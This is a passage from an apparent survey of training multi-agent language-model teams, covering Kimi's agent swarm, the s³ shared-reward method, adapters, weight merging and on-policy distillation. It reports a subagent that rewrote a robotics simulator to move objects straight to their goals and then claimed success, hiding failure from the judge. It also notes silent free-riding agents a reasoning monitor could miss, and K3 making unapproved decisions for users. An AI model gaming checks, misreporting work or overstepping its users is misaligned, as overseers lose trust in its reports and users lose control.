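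Two outside models judged the results on three new tasks. The trained model beat the original in 53.9% of judgements after one cycle and 69.9% after two. The first figure comes from 30 pairs of outputs, each judged six times, and chance could easily move it by nine points. The trained model lost more often than it won on two of the three tasks. The gain after the second cycle is less likely to be due to chance, but it still comes from only three tasks.

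The clearest change was that the model delegated more often without being asked. The original did so in 1 of 110 runs, compared with 48 after one cycle and 87 after two. But the original could already delegate when instructed. When Lee and colleagues told it to choose three to six specialist roles and gave it detailed rules for delegating and checking the work, it used subagents in all 110 runs, and in 103 of them one subagent built on another's code.

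Giving both models those instructions also removed most of the benefit of the first training cycle. Across 11 tasks, eight of them from the training set, the trained model won 62.4% of judgements without the instructions but only 53.5% with them. General instructions, with no plan for the particular task, therefore did much of what the training did. No test of an untrained K2.5 orchestrator is reported, and this result makes that omission more important, since the earlier model may also have been able to direct subagents when given the tools and similar instructions.

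Lee and colleagues argue that team records are better training data than single-agent records. A model trained on team records won 68.3% of judgements against the original model, compared with 64.0% for one trained on more text from single-agent runs. But four of the five tasks compared were training tasks, and the team-trained model was also trained on four others. On the one new task, it won 48.3%, the same as a model trained on a smaller set of single-agent runs.

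Joint training lets subagents improve, but SFT on whole runs brings back the credit assignment problem that PARL avoids, because a successful run can contain bad steps and the model learns to copy those too. In one training example, a subagent's check counted missing values as passing.

Delegation can also hide a failure from the final judge. In a robotics task, the trained model's tests of pushing objects and pulling levers failed, and the orchestrator asked for changes to the simulator. A subagent made the simulator move objects directly towards their goals instead of applying forces to them, then reported success. Five of the six judgements favoured this result over the original model's. A reward based on finished subtasks, such as r_finish, could have the same weakness if it relied on the subagent's report.

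On public benchmarks, Lee and colleagues found gains in research tasks and slight losses in coding after two cycles:

| Benchmark | Original model | After two cycles |
|---|---|---|
| ScienceAgentBench (%) | 28.8 | 31.7 |
| MLR-Bench (out of 10) | 1.58 | 2.40 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (%) | 37.5 | 35.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified (%) | 62.6 | 61.1 |

The coding losses are small enough that they could be due to chance. The trained model did better on MLR-Bench, which asks for a complete machine-learning paper, because it finished 50 out of 60 papers, compared with 31. Its finished papers scored slightly lower on average. None of the models delegated in any of the 180 runs, so the gain didn't come from teamwork. Lee and colleagues did not test general knowledge, instruction following or refusals.

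### What happened to general abilities

Freezing the subagents does not protect the orchestrator's other abilities. Moonshot released K2.5 as one set of weights, so any damage from swarm training could also affect people who never use the swarm.

*Kimi K2.5* does report before-and-after results on general tests, but for a different stage of training. In visual RL, the model practised tasks such as counting objects and reading charts. Its scores on text-only tests of knowledge, science and long documents then went up:

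| Test | Before visual RL | After visual RL | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 84.7 | 86.4 | 87.1 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 84.3 | 86.4 | 87.6 |
| LongBench v2 | 56.7 | 58.9 | 61.0 |

The gains in the second column don't show how swarm training affected the model. The finished model's scores are slightly higher still, which makes a large lasting loss of knowledge unlikely. A smaller loss is possible, because the model also trained on knowledge, reasoning and coding, which could have hidden it. If swarm training had lowered the MMLU-Pro score by two points and other training had raised it by three, the score would still have gone up by one. Moonshot also doesn't say when in this sequence swarm training took place.

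That other training may have helped the model keep its general abilities, as ordinary conversations did in *AgentTuning*. Moonshot used a separate set of judge models to reward helpfulness and strict instruction following across chat, coding and search. The RL method also penalises large changes in the probabilities the model gives to tokens. But it measures each change from the previous version of the model, so many small changes can still add up, as they can in TeamTR.

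K2.5 scored 75.6 on AdvancedIF, a test of instruction following, well above Claude Opus 4.5's 63.1 and below GPT-5.2's 81.1. It was clearly still good at following instructions, but only the final score was published, so we can't tell whether swarm training helped or hurt. The published results also don't include a test of refusing harmful requests. Refusal matters more for an orchestrator than for a chatbot, because an orchestrator can split a harmful job into parts that look harmless to each subagent.

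### The swarm in K2.6 and K3

Moonshot released K2.6 in April 2026. Its announcement, *Kimi K2.6*, says the swarm can now run 300 subagents and 4,000 steps, up from 100 and 1,500. These are the company's own figures, and nobody has independently reproduced them. An earlier version of Moonshot's help page, *K2.6 Agent Swarm*, says the swarm still uses PARL, and Moonshot has not described any changes to the training.

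K2.6 scored 86.3 on BrowseComp with the swarm and 83.2 as a single agent that clears its history. The swarm's lead of 3.1 points is close to the 3.5 points for K2.5, even though K2.6 allowed up to three times as many subagents. On WideSearch, K2.6 scored 80.8 as a single agent, with older tool results removed when its context window filled up. This was higher than the score K2.5 had reached with its swarm less than three months earlier.

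K2.6 also introduced Claw Groups, a preview feature in which the orchestrator directs people as well as other developers' agents. It would be a good test of how well the model works with unfamiliar partners, particularly after K2.5's weak results in *SwarmBench*. Moonshot AI says that its marketing team uses the feature but reports no measurements.

The swarm now runs on K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model from July 2026 that combines nine specialists trained separately with RL, according to the third-party research notes *Kimi K3*. Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), describes an analysis of 391 gravitational-wave events with more than 20 subagents working at once, but gives no benchmark score for the swarm. A single K3 agent with a million-token context window scored 90.4 on BrowseComp without clearing its history. That is higher than K2.6's swarm score, so the longer window may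 have made the swarm partly unnecessary.

Moonshot AI also warns that K3 can be too proactive. When a request is ambiguous or a small problem comes up, K3 may make unexpected decisions for the user. Moonshot links this to training that emphasised long, difficult tasks, and does not single out swarm training. But an orchestrator with this tendency could pass an unapproved decision on to hundreds of subagents, and MMLU-Pro or BrowseComp scores would not reveal the problem.

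## Training a team without roles: s³

In s³ (simple scaling of swarms), a method from November 2026, several copies of one model work on the same problem at the same time, without the orchestrator that assigns work in Kimi K2.5's swarm. Each copy decides when to send and read messages, and all copies receive the same reward. *s³* also compares the trained team with single agents that had an equal amount of training, which the K2.5 report does not do.

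### How the team works and learns

Each agent has its own copy of the task and can generate up to 8,192 tokens of reasoning, tool calls and messages. One tool sends text to a teammate or to the whole team, and another returns unread messages. When a message arrives, the recipient sees who sent it but not what it contains, and can carry on without reading it. An idle agent uses no tokens until a message wakes it. The agents get new random names for every attempt, so they can't learn a habit such as always following agent_1.

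The reward for a team is

R = S × (1 − 0.25 × fraction of the team's token allowance used)

where S is 1 if at least one agent succeeds and 0 otherwise. A successful team that spends half its allowance earns 0.875, and one that spends all of it earns 0.75. A failed team earns 0 however little it spent. If failures also cost tokens, a team facing a hard problem could improve its reward by giving up early.

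The reward depends on the team's best result. If it were the sum of the members' results, a team of four agents that all found the way out of a maze would get four times the reward of a team in which only one did, although one is enough. Larger teams would also get more reward just for being larger. Averaging the results would encourage each agent to solve the problem itself and then argue for its answer.

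For each problem, eight teams make separate attempts, and GRPO compares the rewards of whole teams instead of single agents. Every token the team generated gets the team's advantage, whether it belongs to a message, a move or private reasoning. s³ has no roles, so it doesn't subtract a separate average for each role as MARSHAL does. It also doesn't estimate how much each member contributed to the reward. It relies instead on comparing many teams, so that the updates for habits equally common in winning and losing teams cancel out, while habits more common in winning teams grow stronger.

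Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, the small token penalty pushes teams hard to use fewer tokens late in training, when they nearly always succeed. If all eight teams succeed, four using 40% of their token allowance and four using 80%, their rewards are 0.9 and 0.8. The advantages are then +1 and −1, the same as if half the teams had failed.

### Two tasks that scale differently

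In the number task, each agent receives a private number from 1 to 99, written in words. The team succeeds if any member submits the complete list in ascending order. Sorting a few numbers is easy, so the difficulty is getting all of them to one agent.

Suppose each transfer of a number, which includes sending, reading and recording it, succeeds with probability q. In a team of N agents, a given agent needs N − 1 transfers, so it gets the full set with probability q^(N−1). Any of the N agents will do, so the team's chance of success is at most

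min(1, N · q^(N−1))

With q = 0.7, this limit falls from 1 with four agents to 0.66 with eight and about 0.08 with 16. Adding agents makes the task harder unless their communication becomes more reliable.

In the maze task, each agent looks for the exit from a tree of 391 rooms. There are three doors at each junction, and the exit is one of 27 rooms at the ends of the branches. The shortest route takes 30 moves, but a full search can take 780, usually more than one agent can afford. Any agent can find the exit alone, so messages help only by dividing up the search or pointing a teammate in a better direction. If each solo search succeeds with probability p, best-of-N succeeds with probability

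1 − (1 − p)^N

With p = 0.1, the chance that at least one agent succeeds rises from 34% with four agents to 81% with 16. Here, adding agents helps even if they work independently, so a team has to beat a baseline that rises with the number of agents.

### Combining private numbers

The researchers trained Qwen3-0.6B on the number task in teams of four for 200 updates, without any demonstrations. Success rose from 1.6% to 93.2%. Another version, trained with SFT on its own successful teams with the same number of attempts, reached only 34.9%. It copied everything those teams did, including redundant messages, and learned nothing from failures. A best-of-N comparison is impossible because an agent working alone has no access to the others' numbers.

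At first, about half the teams had a member that never sent its number. Most of the others exchanged numbers in one-to-one messages. In a few early teams, each agent sent exactly one message to everyone, and these teams' success rate was about 30 percentage points higher than that of teams that conversed. By the end, about 80% of teams sent messages this way. Agents also learned to send before reading, with the share that checked their messages first falling from 20% to 0.4%.

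The prompt told the agents to share their numbers and included an example message that sent the number forty-two to the whole team, so they did not have to invent this procedure. The example also influenced their errors. Across all versions, a quarter of the wrong numbers that agents reported as their own were forty-two. RL selected the most effective of several behaviours the model already showed and made it reliable.

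### Why individual rewards failed

When each agent was rewarded only for its own correct list, success reached 12.5%. To see why, suppose for illustration that an agent with all four numbers writes a correct list 60% of the time, and that the agents' errors are independent. If everyone shares, the team succeeds 1 − 0.4⁴, or about 97%, of the time. If one agent withholds its number, only that agent can assemble the full list, so the team's chance falls to 60%. The silent agent's own chance is 60% either way. Staying silent therefore lowers an agent's expected reward when the reward is shared, but under an individual reward it only saves a few tokens.

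Training with individual rewards made the agents more likely to stay silent. The proportion that read messages before sending their own number rose to 48%. Late in training, agents that never sent anything were correct 5.6% of the time, compared with 1.8% for those that did, but the silent agents' teams had a success rate 6.1 percentage points lower. Because GRPO compared all 32 agents working on the same problem, it reinforced the silent agents' behaviour. Fewer agents then had the numbers they needed, because more of them were waiting for others to share.

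The agents don't seem to have planned this. Those that never sent a message mentioned reward or credit in only 1% of their turns, and they intended to send their number in 47%. Agents were more likely to stay silent if a teammate's message had interrupted their first train of thought and they then turned to their inbox. Selfish behaviour can evidently develop without selfish reasoning, so a monitor that looks for such reasoning could miss it.

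Economists call this problem moral hazard in teams. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) applies it to safety work such as checking a claim or warning of a risk, which costs one agent tokens but often benefits another. Extra effort e is worthwhile for the team when it adds more to the team's output Y than it costs. But an agent that receives only a share α of the output will skip the effort when

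α · ∂Y/∂e < c′(e)

where c′(e) is the cost of the extra effort. If a check costs 1 and is worth 4 to the team, an agent with a one-fifth share gains only 0.8 and skips it. In s³, every agent receives the full team reward, so α is 1.

### Searching the maze

For the maze task, the researchers first used SFT to teach Qwen3-1.7B to search smaller trees, using demonstrations written by a script. In these demonstrations, four explorers announced which branch they were taking, reported branches they had finished, and avoided those that teammates had claimed. The solo version learned from the same trees without messages.

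RL training then used the larger trees. In each update, the team and solo versions trained on the same 16 problems, with 512 agent attempts and the same token allowance per agent. The table gives success rates with four agents on 32 new mazes, each tried six times.

| Version | Before RL (%) | After RL (%) |
|---|---|---|
| s³ | 84.9 | 89.6 |
| Individual reward | 84.9 | 90.6 |
| Team reward, no messages | 69.8 | 70.3 |
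| Solo training, best of four | 81.8 | 80.2 |
| s³ without demonstrations | 2.6 | 13.5 |
| Solo training without demonstrations | 12.0 | 15.1 |

After training, s³ led best-of-four by 9.4 points. Of these, 3.1 existed before RL, 4.7 came from the team's improvement during RL, and 1.6 came from a slight decline in the solo version. The lead had a standard error of 3.1 points and fell just short of statistical significance after a correction for multiple comparisons. With six agents, the lead was 7.3 points and was significant after the same correction.

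RL raised the solo agent's success rate per attempt from 36.0% to 38.7% during training, but did not improve its best-of-four result. A reward for individual success does not encourage an agent to search differently from its copies. A tougher baseline would start from the solo demonstrations and reward the best of four independent attempts.

The version with a team reward but no messages comes close to that baseline, but it started at a disadvantage because it learned from team demonstrations in which explorers relied on messages, then lost the ability to send them. It was 15.1 points behind s³ before RL, so its final 19.3-point deficit exaggerates the value of communication. The solo-trained agents also had no messages, yet they scored ten points higher than this version.

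The claim that communication cut repeated work by nearly half relies on a comparison with the same weak control. Agents in that control tended to try the first door on the list, while the solo-trained agents already spread their first moves almost evenly across the three doors.

Individual rewards worked as well as the shared reward in the maze. A teammate's report helps an agent find the exit, and sharing information doesn't reduce the sharer's own chances as directly as it does in the number task. A shared reward is therefore most useful when helping a teammate doesn't benefit the helper, or when developers don't know in advance whether it will.

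The demonstrations mattered much more. Without them, neither version learned to search well, and the team had no advantage. Teams given the demonstrations kept the script's two kinds of message almost unchanged throughout RL. Most of the organisation in the maze therefore came from the script, although *s³* presents organisation as emerging from a shared goal.

RL also did little to make the agents' reports reliable. When an agent declared a branch empty after seeing no more than half of it, the exit was in that branch 13% of the time. In 65% of these false reports, the agent said it had checked every door. Teams in which someone read a false report about the exit's branch succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 89% for other teams. During training, the share of teams in which an agent read a false report fell only from 12% to 10%.

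### Larger teams

The researchers then tested teams of up to 16 agents without further training. With eight agents on the number task, s³ still succeeded about 55% of the time, compared with 2% for imitation. The paper's headline claim that s³ solves over 25 times as many problems comes from this result, and the ratio is so high in large part because the baseline almost always failed. At 12 agents, s³ led both controls by only 17.7 points, and at 16 every version performed poorly. The agents had learned a procedure that works in larger teams than they trained in, but success still declined as the formula predicts.

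In the maze, the lead over best-of-N shrank for a different reason.

| Number of agents | s³'s lead over solo training (points) |
|---|---|
| 1 | −8.3 |
| 2 | +4.7 |
| 4 | +9.4 |
| 6 | +7.3 |
| 8 | +0.5 |
| 12 | −1.6 |
| 16 | 0.0 |

With many agents, independent search found the exit nearly every time, which left little room for communication to help. With communication, four agents did almost as well as six independent ones, and six did almost as well as eight. Tests on harder mazes would show whether larger teams can gain more from communication.

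Extra agents may be more useful in several small teams than in one large team. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave agents running a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model 12 long tasks, such as speeding up code for graphics chips. The agents had no roles or training in teamwork and shared notes on a forum. With 100 agents in total, the best of ten teams of ten beat the best of 100 separate agents on 10 of the 12 tasks. It also beat a single team of 100 on all four tasks where the researchers tested one.

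Wang and colleagues explain this with a simple statistical model. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 100 agents will on average be about 2.5 standard deviations above the average agent, and the best of ten teams about 1.5 above the average team. A single team of 100 gets no such gain, because there are no other teams to choose from. If team and agent scores have the same spread, the ten teams win when an average team is more than about one standard deviation better than an average agent.

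### Why equal budgets matter

Many published gains from teams disappear when the single model gets more attempts. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, audited nine studies and found 123 comparisons in which a team beat a single answer from one model. In 53 of them, the advantage disappeared when the single model produced several answers and combined them, usually by a vote.

In one of the audited studies, by Choi and colleagues, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time on average, and a debate between five agents raised this to 71.5%. But a vote on the five answers that the agents gave before debating was right 74.7% of the time, without the extra computation that the debate required.

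Giving both sides the same number of model calls isn't enough, because agents in a debate also have to read one another's messages. If K agents answer and then revise over T rounds in total, reading only the previous round's messages, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi shows that the debate uses as many tokens as

K·T + (T − 1)·K·(K − 1)·r

independent answers, where r is the answer's share of the tokens in one prompt and answer. Five agents over two rounds make ten calls. But if answers are as long as prompts, r is 0.5 and the debate uses as many tokens as 20 independent answers. The limit in s³ counts only the tokens agents generate, so reading is free. This probably matters little with such short messages, but it would matter for agents that exchange long documents.

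*s³* cites two studies to explain why it matched budgets. One concerns Avalon-M1, a 120-billion-parameter model trained to run a team of specialists. By *s³*'s account, a single agent recovers about three-fifths of the team's gain if it can think for longer, using as many tokens as the team. The Avalon-M1 project did not train a single agent on the same tasks, so the remaining two-fifths could come from practice with the tasks as well as from teamwork.

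The other study, *From Solo to Social Learning* (Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques, 2026), has the same lead author as *s³*. Groups of five agents revised written instructions for their own tasks and could copy one another's. The models' weights stayed fixed, and each agent pursued its own reward. With equal numbers of tokens, access to other agents' instructions improved accuracy by 0.14 points for one model and 0.98 for the other, though both differences could be due to chance. The first model did use a third fewer tokens, but its five agents usually ended up with variations on a single early discovery.

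Other studies found similar results. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) found that single agents matched or beat teams on multi-step questions when both had the same number of thinking tokens. In *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026), a team scored 73.9%, the same as one agent, despite using two to three times as much compute.

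But some teams keep an advantage. In *Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together*, Pappu and colleagues (2026) report that teams that learned written strategies for working together reached 66.7% accuracy, compared with 58.7% for their strongest member with the same compute. The gains were largest where the team could recognise correct reasoning once a member produced it. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) found that debate beat voting by 1.3 points on MMLU-Pro with similar compute, while Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found debate 1.5 points worse on the same test with equal tokens. Differences this small may depend on the model and on how compute is measured.

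The value of communication depends largely on whether the agents know different things. *PACE* includes a proof that if all agents start with the same information and can't get more from elsewhere, their messages can't add information about the answer. Discussion is then just one way to use compute, and voting or longer reasoning might use it better. In the number task, each agent holds something the others need, and in the maze the agents soon discover different rooms. Communication is therefore much more useful in these tasks than in a debate about a mathematics problem, and s³'s results may not carry over to such debates.

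### Small models and untested abilities

The models in s³ have 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, far fewer than most models used as agents. Larger models may need much less training to share a few numbers, and those in the study by Wang and colleagues benefited from working together without such training. A bigger version of s³ would therefore need an untrained team of larger models as a baseline. Both tasks are also artificial, with answers that a program can check and a fixed structure that the agents can learn.

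The researchers trained each version only once, so their error bars reflect variation between repeated tests of the same model but not between training runs. All teammates were copies of the same model, so changing their names did not test whether the model could work with unfamiliar partners.

*s³* includes no test of general abilities. The closest is the single-agent maze result, where the team-trained model, though the better teammate, scored 8.3 points below the solo-trained one. The paper doesn't report how well the team version searched alone before RL, so the gap could come from the demonstrations, from RL or from both.

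There are also reasons to expect training to change the model's behavior outside the tasks. In the number task, a 0.6-billion-parameter model trained on about 200,000 agent attempts at one simple exercise. Its first train of thought shrank from at least 700 words to 65. Such short reasoning is sensible for sorting four numbers, but it could do harm if it carried over to questions that need long reasoning. The KL penalty used in training has the same gap as MARSHAL's.

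The maze models would be better for measuring forgetting, because the solo and team versions had matching demonstrations and equal RL budgets. Running MMLU, IFEval and a refusal test on both versions, before and after RL, would separate any loss caused by learning to work in a team from loss caused by practising mazes.

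## Keeping or combining specialised versions of a model

Mixing in ordinary conversations and training on a model's own outputs are meant to limit the loss of general abilities while one set of weights learns a new skill. A developer can also train a separate specialist for each skill, and either keep the specialists apart using adapters or combine them into one model through merging or on-policy distillation.

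### Adapters

A language model consists largely of matrices that multiply lists of numbers. An adapter (LoRA) leaves such a matrix W alone and trains two thin matrices, B and A. The model then uses their product as a correction:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 16, B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, so together they hold about 131,000 weights, or 0.8% of the number in W. Training never changes W, so removing BA restores the original model exactly.

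That guarantee holds only while the adapter is off. When it is on, the model adds BAx to Wx for every input x, whether x comes from a teammate's message or a question about chemistry. The low rank limits how many directions the correction can take, but not its size or which questions it affects. Two of Zeng, Assis and Wang's three models and the self-reinforced model in *SOTOPIA-π* scored lower on general knowledge with an adapter on. Switching the adapter off for ordinary questions would avoid such losses, but an agent in a team may need both its teamwork skills and its knowledge of chemistry to write a single message.

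Adapters also let the members of a team differ without storing a full model for each. Mao and Perrault (2026), in *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies*, tested this in three games:

- In Cleanup, seven agents share a river and an orchard. Apples grow back only while the river is clean enough, but only eating them earns reward.
- In Overcooked, two cooks make and deliver onion soup.
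- In Commons Harvest, seven agents eat apples from six patches. A patch that loses its last apple never recovers.

Small models couldn't play at all when given basic movement commands. In Cleanup, an untrained Qwen3-4B fired its cleaning beam in 95.8% of its decisions and never turned to face the dirt. RL raised the firing rate to 98.4%, since it can strengthen only actions the model tries. Mao and Perrault therefore gave the agents a menu of actions, such as cleaning the dirt at a certain spot, and used ordinary code to work out the individual moves.

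The agents train with a team version of GRPO. Every agent in a game gets the same advantage, based on the team's result, but each adapter learns only from its own agent's decisions. Small random differences between the agents can then grow into different roles. The table compares this with a single adapter that all the agents share.

| Setup (all with the menu) | Cleanup (apples) | Overcooked (soups) | Commons Harvest (apples) |
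|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.0 | 0.2 | 76.6 |
| One shared adapter | 0.1 | 2.3 | 90.4 |
| One adapter per agent | 93.3 | 6.8 | 95.7 |

With the shared adapter, the agents ended up behaving alike. Cleanup needs some agents to clean while others eat. The shared adapter's score there occasionally jumped to about 55 apples in training before falling back. Commons Harvest doesn't require different roles, so sharing did little harm there.

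Mao and Perrault conclude that the shared adapter struggled because it had to handle different roles, not because it lacked capacity. That is plausible, but seven adapters hold seven times as many weights as one, and no test used a larger shared adapter. Each row also comes from a single training run. A shared adapter could in principle learn separate roles, because the example prompts tell each agent its number. Sharing weights between Feng and colleagues' solver and verifier helped at the larger model size but not at the smaller one.

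The scores alone don't show whether the agents cooperated, but in Cleanup they did divide the work. Three agents ate apples, three cleaned and ate none, and one barely moved. Mao and Perrault checked these roles in only one run. The three eaters' reported counts of 57 to 60 apples each also add up to far more than the average team score of 93.

In Overcooked, the same training produced cooperation only where the task required it. In a kitchen where either cook could make soup alone, one did nearly everything while the other waited in 72% of its decisions, and they never passed each other an item. In a different kitchen, where neither could make soup alone, a trained pair delivered 7.6 soups on average, while each cook alone delivered none.

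The change in Commons Harvest was larger than the score indicated. An untrained team destroyed all six patches by about halfway through the game, whereas a trained team kept two or three alive to the end. In the trained team, about two agents harvested while the rest waited.

Mao and Perrault did not test general abilities with the adapters on, so the study shows how adapters can support different roles but not whether those roles weaken general abilities.

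### Merging

With separate adapters, the developer has a version of the model for every skill. Merging instead combines several specialists into one model by adding their weight changes to the model they all started from, without further training. Yuan, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models*, merged three agents that other groups had trained with RL from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. One wrote code, one used tools and one worked with long documents, and each was built to work alone.

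Averaging the changes is the obvious method, but it weakens any change that only one specialist made. If training raised one weight by 0.03 in the coding agent and did not change it in the other two, the average change is only 0.01. Yuan and colleagues say this matters more after RL than after SFT, because RL changes fewer weights and different tasks often change different ones. Training had changed just 3.2% of the coding agent's weights, compared with 46.2% of the tool agent's and 54.3% of the long-document agent's.

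Their method, RAM (reinforced agent merging), ignores changes of 0.00001 or less and then counts how many specialists changed each weight:

- If no specialist changed it, the weight keeps its original value.
- If one specialist changed it, RAM applies that change in full.
- If two or more changed it, RAM applies the average of their changes.

If only the coding agent raised a weight, by 0.03, that weight therefore goes up by 0.03 in the combined model. If the tool agent also raised it, by 0.01, it goes up by 0.02.

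A variant called RAM+ also enlarges the changes that only one specialist made, to make up for what that specialist loses where changes are averaged. It multiplies them by

λ = 1 + 0.1 × min(shared changes / unique changes, 2)

For the coding agent, only 6.3% of the changes were unique, so the ratio is about 15. The cap reduces it to 2, which gives λ = 1.2. The derivation assumes that all changed weights contribute about equally to the skill, which is unlikely to be exactly true.

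On 12 tests of the three skills, the original model averaged 48.7 and the best specialist 57.8. RAM averaged 64.8 and RAM+ 66.6, compared with 63.3 for the best earlier merging method. On one coding test, LiveBench, RAM+ scored 40.2, compared with 37.7 for the coding specialist and 39.3 for the long-document specialist, so most of its gain over the coding specialist didn't depend on combining skills.

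Yuan and colleagues also used IFEval to check whether merging damaged instruction following. They repeated the test on Llama-3.2-3B, using versions specialised in mathematics, tool use and search. A prompt can contain several instructions, so the table gives the change in both the share of instructions followed and the share of prompts in which every instruction was followed. Loose scoring allows small formatting differences.

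| Model | Instructions, loose | Instructions, strict | Whole prompt, loose | Whole prompt, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, coding specialist | +3.96 | +3.72 | +3.52 | +5.52 |
| Qwen, RAM | +1.44 | +1.56 | +0.74 | 0.00 |
| Qwen, RAM+ | 0.00 | +0.36 | −1.10 | −1.29 |
| Llama, search specialist | −2.27 | −2.64 | −3.70 | −4.62 |
| Llama, task arithmetic | −1.08 | −1.44 | −2.03 | −1.48 |
| Llama, RAM | −2.51 | −1.92 | −3.70 | −3.33 |
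| Llama, RAM+ | −3.71 | −2.04 | −5.18 | −3.70 |

RAM improved three of Qwen's four scores and left the other unchanged. With 541 prompts, the whole-prompt scores have a standard error of about two points, so these gains could be due to chance. Every merging method lowered all four of Llama's scores, by up to 13.5 points. But all four scores had already fallen in each of the three Llama specialists before merging, so much of the drop may have come from the specialists.

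Task arithmetic, a simpler method that adds up scaled versions of the changes, preserved Llama's instruction following better than RAM on every measure. This is probably because scaling down a specialist's changes weakens their side effects as well as the skill they add. RAM applies more of the changes at full strength, which would preserve both. RAM+ goes further in the same direction and did worse than RAM on all four measures for both models.

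Merging members of one team could be harder. The three Qwen specialists do different kinds of work, so the prompt usually makes clear which skill the model needs. A model merged from the cleaner and eater in Cleanup would get nearly the same prompt for both roles and have to choose between them, much like the shared adapter that failed there.

### On-policy distillation

On-policy distillation combines specialists by training a new student model on their probabilities. The student attempts a task, and a specialist teacher then reads the attempt. At each token, the teacher gives its own probabilities for what should come next. The loss is the KL divergence between student and teacher, averaged over the tokens the student wrote:

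L = average over tokens of Σ_v π_S(v) · ln[π_S(v) / π_T(v)]

Here v runs over the possible next tokens, and π_S and π_T are the student's and teacher's probabilities given the text so far.

This gives the student a signal at every token, whereas RL usually gives one reward for a whole attempt. It also teaches the student what to do after its own mistakes. SFT on the teacher's transcripts doesn't, because a good teacher rarely makes the same mistakes.

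The Upstage Solar Team (2026), in *Solar Open 2 Technical Report*, describes using this method with twelve teachers. Solar Open 2 is a 250-billion-parameter model from the Korean company Upstage. After general SFT and RL, Upstage trained the twelve specialists separately:

- three for reasoning, in mathematics, science and code
- five for agent work, including search, software and office tasks
- four for instruction following, human preferences, safety and abstention.

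In the last stage, each prompt goes to one teacher, and the student learns only from that teacher's probabilities. The loss covers all 196,608 tokens in the vocabulary, and Upstage adds no reward for correct answers. The student needs only one attempt at each problem, while GRPO needs several. But Upstage gives up the chance for RL to push the student beyond its teachers.

The teachers for safety and instruction following protect these abilities, much as the conversations in *AgentTuning* did, but abilities without a teacher get no such protection. The finished model has strong general abilities, scoring 86.2 on MMLU-Pro and 80.0 on IFBench, a harder relative of IFEval. But the main results in *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* omit scores for the teachers and for the model before distillation, so they don't show what the student kept or lost.

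*Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026), by the Agents-A1 Team at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, does report those stages. The team fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model on agent data from every domain at once, trained specialist teachers, and then distilled them into the fine-tuned model. The table also includes tests of long documents, expert questions (HLE), scientific research and tool use (VitaBench).

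| Test | Original | After SFT | Specialist teacher | Final student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFBench | 70.2 | 68.7 | 82.0 | 80.6 |
| LongBench V2 | 59.0 | 58.3 | 62.4 | 60.2 |
| HLE, with tools | 47.4 | 41.6 | 47.8 | 47.6 |
| FrontierScience-Research | 2.5 | 31.7 | 54.3 | 40.0 |
| VitaBench | 26.0 | 37.3 | 44.2 | 38.8 |

SFT lowered the scores on IFBench, LongBench V2 and HLE, and distillation brought all three back to at least their original level. The first two drops were small enough to be due to chance, but the HLE drop was larger, at 5.8 points. Distillation closed about 89% of the gap between the fine-tuned model and the teacher on IFBench, but only 22% on VitaBench.

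This is the most direct evidence here that distillation can repair damage from agent training, but only for abilities that had their own teachers. The instruction-following teacher was trained specifically to satisfy checkable constraints like those in IFBench. *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* doesn't report the student's scores on MMLU or on refusing harmful requests, which would better test abilities the training left out.

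Kimi K3 uses a similar method at a much larger scale. According to a third-party summary of Moonshot AI's technical report, the model's nine specialists cover three domains (general, agentic and coding) at three levels of reasoning effort. The student receives a reward based on the matching teacher's probabilities, capped so that extreme values don't dominate. The summary doesn't include scores from before and after distillation, or mention whether any specialist practised directing the swarm.

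Moonshot AI warns that K3's output may become highly unstable if it takes over a session that another model began, or if the software leaves out its earlier reasoning. The company attributes this to training in which K3 always had its full reasoning history, and doesn't attribute it to distillation. A team that hands a conversation from one model to another could run into this problem even if K3 does well on every benchmark.

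### Recovering abilities lost during training

The teachers can be checkpoints, which are copies of a single model saved during training, instead of separate specialists. In *Agentic-OPD*, Bian, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer questions using a search tool and saved 100 checkpoints. The last checkpoint solved 2,808 of the validation questions, but 4,553, or 62% more, were each solved by at least three checkpoints.

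Some of that difference is due to chance rather than lost ability. If each of the 100 checkpoints independently had a 5% chance of solving a question, there would be an 88% chance that at least three of them solved it. Real checkpoints are not independent, but the larger total could still include many borderline questions that the model never reliably knew how to answer.

To recover what was lost, Bian and colleagues use the best checkpoint as a student. They repeatedly choose as its teacher the checkpoint that solves the most questions the student still gets wrong, giving extra weight to questions that recent teachers haven't covered. The student learns only from its failed attempts, and only on problems where the teacher succeeds more often. These filters matter because most of the teachers are worse than the student overall. Without these filters, accuracy on two search tests rose by only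 about half a point, compared with about three points for the full method.

Across seven search tests, average accuracy rose from 35.6% to 38.4% for the 3-billion-parameter model, from 38.8% to 46.2% for a 7-billion-parameter model, and from 47.8% to 50.4% for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The smallest model also improved on average in tool use, online shopping, simulated science and household tasks, though not on every test.

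Distillation was designed to reverse forgetting, but in the Qwen3 model the recovery was incomplete and distillation caused some new forgetting. On 2,000 validation questions, the distilled student correctly answered 60 that it had been getting wrong, but it began to miss 45 others. A difference that large would arise by chance about one time in six, and Bian and colleagues had picked the best version of the student using the same questions. One older checkpoint could still solve 78 questions that the improved student got wrong.

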